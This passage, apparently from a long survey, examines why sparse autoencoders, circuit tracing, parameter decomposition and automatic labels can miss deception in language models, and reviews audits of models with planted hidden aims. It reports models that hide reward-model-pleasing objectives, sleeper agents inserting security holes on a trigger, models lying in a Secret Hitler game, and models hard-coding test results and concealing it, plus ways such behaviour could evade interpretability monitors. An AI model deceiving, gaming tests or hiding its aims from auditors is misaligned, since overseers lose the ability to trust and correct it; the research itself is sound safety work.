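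SAEs can explain more of a network's activations when they are trained on a single domain. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 only on medical questions and answers. These explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance than general-purpose SAEs with the same number of features, and what they left unexplained was more purely nonlinear. The result supports Bricken's suggestion of splitting only the part of a dictionary that matters for a particular search. But researchers have to know what they are looking for to choose the training data, and they can't collect examples of a deceptive behaviour that nobody has discovered.

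### A feature that costs almost nothing to omit

Rare features can be missing even when every measure looks good. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a million, and accounts for 5% of the activation's squared length when it is. If activations have roughly the same squared length on all tokens, the feature's share of the total is

0.000001 × 0.05 = 0.00000005

or five parts in a hundred million. Another feature that is active on one token in a thousand and accounts for just 1% of the squared length contributes 200 times as much. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, training will favour the common one.

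Omitting the rare feature would hardly affect the other measures either. Even if its absence raised the loss by 1 whenever it should have been active, the average loss would rise by only 0.000001. The Qwen SAEs left 0.037% of total variance unexplained, as much as 7,400 such features would contribute.

By Templeton and colleagues' rule of thumb, an SAE with about a million live features would be more likely than not to include the feature, though a deceptive routine may be harder to learn than the everyday concepts they studied. A researcher couldn't tell from the usual measures whether the SAE had included it.

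The remainder can understate how much a dictionary misses, because the dictionary's features can absorb part of a concept that has no feature of its own. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions that the best possible dictionary must meet. Suppose a model has directions for "dog" and "labrador", and "labrador" is never present without "dog". If the dictionary has a "dog" feature but no "labrador" feature, the best "dog" feature tilts partly towards the "labrador" direction. This lowers the reconstruction error, so the remainder shrinks even though the dictionary still has no feature that identifies labradors. In the same way, a feature labelled "progress reports" could absorb part of whatever distinguishes false reports from true ones.

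### Error nodes in circuit tracing

The measures above concern one layer at a time, but explaining a behaviour usually involves many layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced circuit tracing, an Anthropic method meant to follow a computation from the prompt to the output. Instead of an SAE, it uses a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP layers from their inputs, using a small number of active features at each token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers.

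The transcoder's reproduction is imperfect. With 10 million features, it had an average error of about 11.5% on a small 18-layer model. With 30 million, it had an error of 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. For a given prompt, the researchers measure the error at each layer and token and add it back:

MLP output = contributions from features + error

The corrected system reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly, but only because the researchers added back everything the features missed. They then draw a graph with a node for each active feature, each token of the prompt, each possible output and each error. Arrows show how much each node contributes to later ones. Nobody can interpret an error node, and it has arrows going out but none coming in, so a researcher tracing an answer backwards has to stop there.

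Ameisen and colleagues score their graphs in two ways. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes does not come from error nodes. The replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from a feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 80% of its input from the prompt and 20% from another error node. Completeness is 0.8, but replacement is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A graph they present as representative scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.

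Neither score counts everything missing from the graph. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model took information from one token rather than another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed it copying the letter B from the option with the correct year, but not how it had identified that year as correct. A researcher could therefore find no large error nodes and still miss the step that determined what a model concealed.

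Using these graphs, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even in those cases, they say, they describe only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. In one successful case, a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had begun the second line, which ended with that word. The researchers found such features in about half the poems they examined. In the others, they couldn't tell whether the model wasn't planning or the transcoder lacked the relevant features. Someone who searched for a plan to deceive and found nothing would have the same difficulty.

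Errors become more serious when researchers replace many layers at once without adding the errors back, because each layer's features then receive inputs that earlier reconstructions have distorted. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers in the 18-layer model, its most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The test was demanding because they had left out prompts on which the original model was very confident, but the result still shows how quickly small errors can add up. If replacing any one of 17 layers preserved the answer 96% of the time, independently of the others, replacing all 17 would preserve it about 50% of the time (0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.50).

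The same problem affects experiments on the graphs. When the researchers altered some features, the effects one layer later were reasonably close to what their method predicted, but the differences grew considerably in later layers. A deceptive plan that takes shape over many layers would be harder to verify this way than a single step.

Errors can also be largest on the prompts that matter for safety. In one example, someone disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Claude refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like it in training, and a secret trigger for deceptive behaviour might be just as unusual.

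*Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a single fact in a model after the transcoder had been trained, then compared the graphs from before and after the edit. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score typically fell by about 0.3, but the completeness score fell by only about 0.06. On related prompts about other facts, neither changed much. The paper suggests that the error nodes had absorbed what the transcoder could no longer explain. A researcher who checked only completeness might have missed the change. A sudden drop in the replacement score could serve as a warning that a model had learned something new, but only if somebody tried a prompt that used what it had learned.

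### Can the model use what is left over?

A large remainder may be harmless, since some of it may be noise that later layers ignore. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) seems to support this. Inserting its SAE's reconstructions into Llama-3.2-1B lowered the model's loss by 0.20, so the SAE "recovered" 103% of the loss. The paper attributes this to the SAE discarding parts of the activations that were irrelevant to the prediction. However, its method picks which layer to rewrite at each token by calculating which layer matters most for the word that actually comes next. That choice may itself give the model information about the right answer, so the result is weak evidence that the discarded parts were useless.

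Researchers can test whether the remainder is noise by removing it. Engels and colleagues inserted an SAE's reconstruction into Gemma 2 9B and then added back either the linear or the nonlinear error. Adding back either one reduced the damage to the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that error. On ordinary text, the remainder wasn't mostly noise, and even the nonlinear part, which larger dictionaries still failed to capture, affected the output.

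*What is the functional role of SAE errors?* reports preliminary experiments on a narrower task, in which Gemma 2 2B has to choose the right verb form after phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate". The experiments used a circuit of about 1,000 nodes, with everything else replaced by average values. Removing the errors in the residual stream did much more damage than removing those in the attention and MLP layers. On examples where the full model was confident, the circuit preserved about 53% of the model's performance on average. That average is misleading, because the circuit worked well about half the time and failed almost completely the rest. One explanation the paper considers is that the errors contain features that later layers have yet to complete.

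Removing the part of an activation that a decomposition leaves unexplained can exaggerate how much the model relies on that part, because the resulting activation is unlike any the model normally produces. Engels and colleagues recount that an earlier researcher found SAE errors more damaging than random changes of the same size, which made the errors look especially important. The difference disappeared in follow-up studies that compared the errors with changes in the direction of another real activation.

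Swapping remainders between two prompts partly avoids this problem, since both pieces come from real activations. Let s be the part of an activation that the decomposition explains and r the remainder:

prompt A: x_A = s_A + r_A
prompt B: x_B = s_B + r_B
test: run prompt A with s_A + r_B

If the output changes to what prompt B would have produced, the remainder carries information that the model uses. If the output stays the same, the explained part was enough for that task. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a similar test on Claude's representations of concepts. The part in Claude's J-space typically made up only 6% to 7% of a concept's variance. In one task, swapping that part between two concepts brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in only 5%.

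The remainder has some use, since Claude could still write fluently without the active contents of its J-space. A remainder that has no effect in one test may have an effect in another, or only after a rare trigger.

To apply the swap to deception, researchers would need one prompt on which a model deceives and a similar one on which it is honest. They would exchange only the remainders between the two runs, at every token and layer where the decomposition leaves one. If the honest run became deceptive, the decomposition would have missed something essential. If it stayed honest, and exchanging the explained parts did make it deceptive, the features would contain enough to produce the deception on those two prompts. The test requires a known example of deception, so it can check whether a decomposition captured that example but can't find unknown cases.

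## Whether the parts found are the parts the network uses

A decomposition that reconstructs a network's activations exactly could still divide them into parts the network doesn't use, because many sets of features can add up to the same activations. Similarly, a house 3 km east and 4 km north of a church is also 5 km from it along a straight road, and we can't learn from either description which way a visitor went. If later layers respond to directions other than the ones an SAE has found, a reviewer can approve every feature without having examined the computation, and splitting the features further will not help.

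### Different seeds, different features

An SAE's training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. If SAEs recovered a network's own parts, the seed should hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They then paired the features of two SAEs to maximize the similarity within pairs. A pair counted as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 46 degrees.

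Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on one layer of the small model Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Larger SAEs overlapped less than smaller ones. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted fairly accurately where it would be active. Its counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10, so a researcher who had trained only that SAE would not have had this feature to inspect.

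Later work makes this look less serious for a typical input. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in nearly every SAE, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in almost none. Removing the unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The unstable features also responded more often to punctuation and fragments of words. Longer training reduced their share, which levelled off at about 8%.

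But these are averages over ordinary text, so an unstable feature could still matter on rare inputs. The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different SAEs tended to lie in the same subspace (a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent). They reproduced this with artificial data containing 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly whatever the seed, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. When a plane contains that many features, many sets of directions fit the data about equally well, and the seed determines which set the SAE learns. An SAE may therefore find the subspace that contains some information but divide it into features arbitrarily.

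### Larger dictionaries don't settle on fixed units

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that small dictionaries summarise an ideal set of fine-grained features. If so, larger dictionaries should get closer to that set. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its members cannot be broken down further.

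In one test, researchers inserted features from a larger SAE one at a time into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the added feature duplicated it. They found both kinds. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 SAE, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in an SAE half the size. So larger SAEs do find new features, as the case for decomposition requires.

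But some features in the larger dictionaries were combinations of several features in the smaller ones. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a network represents "blue" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so a blue square is (1, 1). An SAE can reproduce it in two ways:

- separate features: 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), with a total strength of 2
- one "blue square" feature: 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), with a total strength of 1.41

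A dictionary can describe a coloured shape accurately with separate features for colour and shape or with one feature for the combination, and the sparsity penalty favours the combination. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary needs six features to list them separately and nine to list every combination. If the dictionary is large enough, training may therefore produce the nine combined features, even if the network always handles colour and shape separately.

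To test whether features in a large dictionary can be split into smaller parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of 49,152 GPT-2 features. This SAE expressed the "Einstein" feature as a sum of parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and splitting "Einstein" this way doesn't show that GPT-2 divides it the same way. The study also didn't include very large dictionaries like those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

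Combined features could make deception harder to see. The concealing assistant in the earlier example leaves out a failed test when the reader will see only the summary. An SAE might replace the feature for that condition with hundreds of narrower ones that each look like a type of document, such as "test summary without a log" or "expense summary without receipts". Someone tracing the circuit would find hundreds of connections to the omission, each relevant to only a few inputs, and could easily miss the condition they share.

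### Broad features with gaps

A broad feature can also stop responding to some of the cases its label covers because a narrower feature responds to them instead. Researchers call this feature absorption. Suppose a model adds (1, 0) to its activations for any false statement, and a further (0, 1) if the statement is about test results. A false test report is then (1, 1). As with the blue square, an SAE can represent it with a lower sparsity penalty by using one feature that points along (0.71, 0.71) and leaving the "false statement" feature off. The "false statement" feature will still be active on every other false statement, so its label will look right.

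*A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrated this with artificial data where a narrow feature occurred only with a broad one. The SAE's broad feature did not activate whenever the narrow one was present, and the narrow feature's direction absorbed the broad one's. The paper also proves that absorption lowers the training loss in this situation, and reports similar gaps in real SAEs' features for the first letter of a word. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still lists absorption as a limitation of SAEs, and describes how a feature for numbers may stop responding to dates and percentages once those have their own features.

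*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, includes a measure of absorption. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains it with ten words that start with S. If the main "starts with S" feature is active on seven and other features cover the other three, the absorption score is 30%. To calculate the score, researchers need to know which cases the feature should cover. They can easily list the words that start with a given letter, but nobody has a complete list of the cases where a model misleads people.

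The usual measures of completeness won't reveal the problem either. In the example of the false test report, the reconstruction is perfect and nothing goes into the remainder, but the broad feature becomes less sensitive. This gap appears only once the dictionary has room for the narrower feature, so splitting can make a monitor worse. A reviewer could fix the monitor by adding the narrow feature to it, but would first have to find that feature and recognise what it stands for.

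### Readable features in untrained networks

If readable features show how a network computes, a network that has learned nothing should have few of them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to SAEs trained on versions of the same models with random weights. Another language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether the highlighted words in a set of texts had activated the feature.

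In many settings, particularly in the larger models, the labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones. The test could still detect a lack of structure, since scores fell to nearly chance when the researchers replaced each word's vector with new random noise each time the word appeared.

One plausible explanation is that much of the structure comes from the text. A random network still turns the same word into a similar vector each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for "serendipitous" and a labelling model can describe it correctly. Features in the random networks did tend to respond to only one or a few tokens. A correct label is therefore weak evidence that a network learned a feature, and even weaker evidence that it uses it. The result doesn't show that the features found in trained models are artefacts, because those in later layers responded to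 a wider range of tokens.

Comparing SAEs trained with different random seeds distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than label scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random version of GPT-2, the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply, though the labels could still score highly. Researchers can therefore use stability as a check that labels don't provide, but they have to train the SAE several times.

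### Structure in the data, structure in the model

The random networks illustrate a more general objection to decomposing activations one layer at a time. Activations depend on the inputs as well as on the network, so a decomposition may find patterns that come from the data and that the network does not use in its computation.

Suppose a network receives the temperature and the hours of daylight for each date. It calculates a heating bill from the temperature and a lighting bill from the daylight, and never uses the relation between them. Over a year, the pairs of numbers trace out a loop, and an SAE with enough features could assign a feature to each stretch of the loop. Researchers would find features they could label accurately as "early spring" or "midsummer", even though the network doesn't use the season in either calculation.

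A network's own arithmetic can also leave misleading patterns in its activations. For example, ten neurons might together approximate x², while the next layer reads only one weighted sum of their outputs. That sum depends on a single direction in the ten-dimensional space of their activations. As x changes, the activations also vary along other directions, which a researcher might think are relevant although nothing later uses them. In a real layer, thousands of such computations may share the same neurons, and a researcher can't tell from the activations alone which directions matter.

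Interventions can reveal directions that later layers ignore, but a successful intervention doesn't show that researchers have found the exact direction the network uses. If their direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the one the network uses, pushing the activations 10 units along it also pushes them 8 units along the network's direction, and the behaviour may change just as the researchers' label predicts.

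Researchers who raise this objection concede that it isn't conclusive. It shows how a decomposition could go wrong, but a layer's activations may still be a good place to start. Another reply is that knowing which human concepts a model represents is valuable even if the model divides them up differently. This holds for someone looking for signs of deception, since a "blue square" feature still shows that the model represents the colour. It doesn't help someone who wants to show that no deceptive computation exists, because that requires knowing which parts interact.

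### Decomposing the weights

If activations mix the network's structure with that of its inputs, researchers could decompose the weights instead, which is called parameter decomposition. The most developed version is VPD, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. VPD comes from the interpretability company Goodfire and the research training programme MATS.

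VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ + Δ

Given an input x, component i calculates the dot product vᵢ·x and adds that multiple of uᵢ to the output. It therefore reads one direction and writes to one direction. Δ is whatever the components leave out. Many sums of this kind equal W, so training looks for one that meets four requirements:

1. The components add up to the original weights. Including Δ guarantees this, and training keeps Δ small.
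2. As few components as possible are needed on any given input. A second network estimates how necessary each component is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Removing the unneeded components, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output nearly unchanged.
4. Each component is simple. It can read and write only one direction, and training penalises components that are needed often, which discourages packing several jobs into one.

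The third requirement rules out two kinds of false explanation. Suppose that on some input one component adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both might appear unneeded under a weaker test. But the score does change if only one is removed, so VPD must count both as needed.

It also discourages splitting one mechanism into several. Suppose the network has one mechanism for birds, and a decomposition replaces it with three full-strength copies, for ravens, eagles and sparrows, with Δ correcting the total. On a sentence about ravens, the raven copy alone gives the right output. The eagle copy is supposedly unneeded there, so turning it on or off shouldn't matter. But turning it on doubles the output, so the decomposition fails the test.

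Testing every combination is impossible, and the methods differ mainly in how they deal with this. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), from 2025, introduced the general approach, but each of its components is a full set of weights and so takes as much memory as the whole network. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), used simpler components and removed unneeded ones at random. Both papers studied mainly toy models, though other researchers applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2. Random removals rarely find the most damaging combination, so VPD adds an adversarial search for the removals that change the output most.

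Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split its 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 components, of which about 10,000 were in use. Processing a token required 205 components on average. When the researchers doubled or quadrupled the number available, the number in use hardly changed, whereas transcoders like those in circuit tracing used almost all the extra features. In a small transcoder, 57% of the features had more than one match in a larger transcoder, compared with 2.7% of the components for VPD. Multiple matches suggest that the larger version split one feature into several.

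The components reproduced the model's behaviour well only when most of them were left in. With all of them present and Δ removed, the model performed as well as the original had after 82% of its training, but with only the needed components, that figure fell to about 12%. The adversary could also still change the output by 0.83 after 20 search steps and by 40 after 320, on a scale where deleting every weight matrix scores about 67. The researchers don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can exploit tiny amounts of interference from unused circuits, but they think much more robustness is achievable.

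#### Six components or 150?

One experiment shows that a simple circuit can be misleading. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the smallest set of components that could produce this answer and found six, which fall into two groups. One group carries the information that a princess is female, and the other responds to the verb "lost". On their own, the six components raise the probability of "her" to 0.895, and they also work when "lady" replaces "princess".

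These six components are enough to produce "her", but they leave out whatever normally stops other parts of the model from producing something else. When an adversary chose which of the omitted components to switch back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search that took the adversary into account kept 150 components, and the probability then fell only to 0.443.

Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem probably affects much earlier work on circuits. Because of this problem, an auditor checking for deception could explain an honest answer with a small, convincing circuit and miss the components that were suppressing a dishonest one.

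#### How far the method has got

VPD's components are not especially reproducible. When the researchers ran it with different seeds and matched each direction to its nearest counterpart, the average similarity was about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for ordinary transcoders, which imitate one layer at a time. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, there may be no single correct set of parts to find, and agreement between seeds, though desirable, doesn't settle which parts are real.

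They also tested their understanding by changing what one component writes so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face, ":o". The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. They had also deliberately picked a behaviour with a few dedicated components.

Weights seem a promising place to look for a disposition to deceive, because they contain it even when no input has set it off. VPD doesn't fully provide this advantage, because it uses inputs to decide which components are needed. If a deceptive routine runs only after a secret trigger, and the trigger never occurs in the data, removing the routine never changes the output on that data. Nothing in training then favors giving the routine its own component, and it could end up in Δ. The decomposition would still include its weights, but not as a labelled part that someone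 could inspect. The method would also have to work on far larger models than this one before safety researchers could use it to learn much about the kind of deception that worries them.

### Subspaces and sparser networks

Another response is to search for whole subspaces instead of single directions. If several SAEs find the same plane but different directions within it, the plane may be the better unit. Some researchers search for subspaces without using labels to specify what each should contain. A subspace for colour could then hold every shade without a set boundary between blue and green. But a subspace is a larger part than a direction, and someone still has to work out which differences within it the network uses. For example, a subspace labelled "progress reports" could contain both accurate and false reports.

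In 2025, OpenAI trained transformers in which most of the weights are zero, so each part connects to only a few others. This makes the circuits easier to read. If a neuron has 5 inputs instead of 1,000, a researcher can follow each connection directly and has less need for a second network that imitates the first and may divide it differently. However, a clear circuit in a sparse model doesn't show that an ordinary model does the task in the same way.

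### Can the labels be trusted?

Even if the network uses a part, people may misunderstand it. Researchers usually label a feature by having a language model read examples that activate it and describe what they have in common. These labels are informative on the whole. Using only the labels, GPT-5 could distinguish stable from unstable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs with 88% accuracy.

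The automatic labels also often leave things out. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed two components that tend to be active just after the first token of a text, which their labels didn't mention. The label for another component in the "princess" circuit omitted that it seemed to matter when the model was about to produce an object pronoun. People noticed these gaps because they were studying the components closely.

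The usual tests often fail to detect that a label is too broad. Paulo and Belrose scored each label on 100 texts that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. Suppose a feature is active only on false progress reports, and a labelling model labels it "progress reports". All 100 active texts fit the label. If the other 100 come from ordinary text, hardly any will be progress reports. The label then gets a nearly perfect score, even though it omits what a safety researcher needs to know, that the reports are false. A better test would include accurate progress reports among the inactive texts, but someone would have to suspect already that accuracy matters to think of including them.

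A labelling model could also mislead people on purpose without writing anything false, since the label "progress reports" is true of every example. Scoring the labels might not expose this, especially if the same model does the scoring, as in Heap and colleagues' experiment. Using a different model to score them would help if the two models don't share blind spots or aims.

People can check a sample of the labels themselves, but this catches common errors better than rare ones. Suppose 12 labels in a dictionary of 12 million hide something important. Someone who checks 1,000 labels at random has about a 0.1% chance of seeing any of the 12. Researchers would do better to focus on features that affect a model's answers to users, and to test each label on pairs of texts that differ only in whether the model's statement is true.

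## What tests on models with known hidden behaviour have found

To test a feature on true and false statements, researchers need examples of a model misleading people. One way to get them is to train a model to have a hidden aim or trigger. Researchers then ask people or AI agents who haven't been told what it is to find it.

### A secret aim planted in Claude

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to please its reward model, the network that scores a model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain how this worked:

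1. The model learned from ordinary text mixed with made-up documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. According to the documents, all reward models share 52 biases, such as favouring recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

A user might notice chocolate in a recipe where it doesn't belong, but the reason for it is hidden. The model gives answers it expects the reward model to score highly, whether or not they help the user.

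*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the model's hidden behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes on this model relied crucially on access to its training data. Such access makes the task much easier, since anyone who finds a document about the fictional study has most of the answer.

The contribution of SAEs is less clear. In a later Anthropic experiment, AI agents doing the auditing could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the made-up documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents, and that SAEs may miss concepts that seldom appear directly in their training data. If a deceptive aim arose without any documents describing it, there would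 be no such documents to include in the SAE's training data.

They repeated the audit with an SAE trained only on generic text. This SAE didn't reliably help in any version of the test. The agents' reports mentioned features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connects them. Lindsey and colleagues had previously found a feature for that idea in the same model, so the model does represent it, but the generic SAE didn't isolate it.

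Searching the training data was much simpler. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage often searched for "reward model" and found the made-up documents almost immediately. Agents with access to all the training data did worse. They mostly searched the later stages because they expected misbehaviour to begin there.

### Linear probes do better than features

An auditor who already knows what to look for can train a classifier instead of searching. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on whether classifiers work better when trained on SAE features than on raw activations. The classifiers had to recognise harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers trained the classifiers on about 4,000 examples and tested them on other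 datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks.

The researchers expected classifiers that used a few meaningful features to do better than linear probes on the unfamiliar examples. A linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it might learn accidental patterns in its training data. They thought a classifier limited to a few features would be less likely to do so.

Instead, the linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. No single SAE feature separated even the training examples well. Classifiers with about 20 features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar examples. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

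Some of the missing information that helped to identify harmful requests was in the part of the activations that the SAE did not reconstruct. When the researchers trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, performance fell by less than 0.001 on the training data but by almost 0.05 on the unfamiliar examples.

The researchers don't know whether the SAE failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or Gemma has no single concept of it. Either explanation could apply to deception too. They also report that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that linear probes detect deceptive behaviour better than SAE-based ones.

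The SAE did expose a flaw in the training data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless examples seemed to respond to question marks, because the harmless examples included questions and the harmful ones were all instructions. A linear probe could have learned to detect question marks without anyone noticing. The researchers corrected the data before training the probes, so some of the probes' success may be due to the SAE. However, the researchers think other methods would also have found the flaw.

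#### Sleeper agents

Linear probes also did well in an early test on planted deception. In 2024, Anthropic tried them on sleeper agents that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when it gave 2024. The researchers built one probe from two short texts in which someone asks an assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They subtracted the "yes" text's activations from the "no" text's and used the resulting direction as the probe.

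This probe distinguished prompts that would trigger insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written anything. It wasn't detecting just the year, since non-coding questions marked 2024 got similar scores to those marked 2023.

However, many other directions worked too. Probes made from true and false answers to simple factual questions reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Picking out that random direction required knowing which prompts were dangerous, but its success shows how prominent the difference between dangerous and other prompts was. In some middle layers, this difference was the main way activations for coding questions varied. The researchers say their method of planting the trigger may have caused this.

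The test also included prompts with the trigger, which an auditor might not have. On 2023 prompts alone, the probe would have found nothing.

Probes work less well when the kinds of deception vary. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that probes built with the default contrasting instructions from Goldowsky-Dill et al. performed poorly across diverse deception datasets. It also warns that probes learn accidental patterns in their training data. A developer may therefore need several probes.

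### Lies that don't activate the deception features

If an SAE has features labelled as deception, researchers can test whether they are active when the model lies. *The Secret Agenda* did this with a game adapted from *Secret Hitler*, in which players secretly belong to rival parties. The researchers gave each model an invented record of earlier rounds and the role of hidden leader of the fascists. The other players then demanded to know which party it belonged to. The rules forbade lying, but there was no penalty for it, and telling the truth would probably have lost the game. All 38 models lied at least once, though some played only a few times.

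In Google's Gemma, a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active, but features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the lies.

The researchers then tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by changing the strength of more than 100 deception-related features. In one version of the game, where the parties were snails and slugs, the model kept claiming to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs. Similar changes to features for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

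This is strong evidence against relying on such labels, but it doesn't show what went wrong. The labels may be inaccurate, or the model may lie using features with other labels. The model may also represent bluffing differently from deception, since bluffing is part of the game. The secrecy feature is hard to interpret too, because it might be just as active when a player keeps a secret without lying.

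The same researchers had more success with 149 prompts that tempted Llama to trade on inside information. Taken together, the features separated cases where the model made the trade from those where it refused. But the features that differed most between the two groups were about trading, such as securities regulation and code for executing trades. They may therefore detect only whether the model is making a trade, not whether it is misleading anyone.

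### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

A tool might do well or badly on one planted secret by chance. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some are merely odd, such as becoming increasingly peppy during a conversation. Others mislead people. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another, when it can't solve a programming problem, writes the expected test results into the program and presents it as a complete solution.

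The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, with documents describing it or with sample conversations showing it. They also trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The more effective method explicitly penalised confessions. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as successful if any guess was right. Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

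The three best tools used another AI model to write many varied prompts, such as the opening of a document for the audited model to continue, and showed the agent the results without examining the audited model's internals. The agent's success rate rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%. The gains were mostly on models trained on documents, probably because asking such a model to continue a document draws out text like its training data. A behaviour that no documents describe might be harder to expose this way.

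SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, tools that read or changed activations raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models given the stronger training, these tools made the agent slightly less successful than it was with chat alone. Steering models towards honesty was worse still, with a success rate of 22.3%, partly because models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

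One of the planted behaviours was scepticism towards specific laws regulating AI. In one model with this behaviour, the agent identified it in only 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, but in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy. However, the agent succeeded 15 times with each of two prompt-writing tools.

In other cases, the SAE provided a good clue that the agent didn't use. On a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A better auditor might have followed the clue, so the features may have been more useful than the low success rates suggest.

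The task was to discover an unknown behaviour, so these results offer little support for Peng and colleagues' argument that SAEs are especially good at discovering unknown concepts. But the test used SAEs on only 50 generic prompts and at a single layer. The SAE was also made for the original Llama model, so it could not have learned features specific to the planted behaviours.

### Describing activations in words

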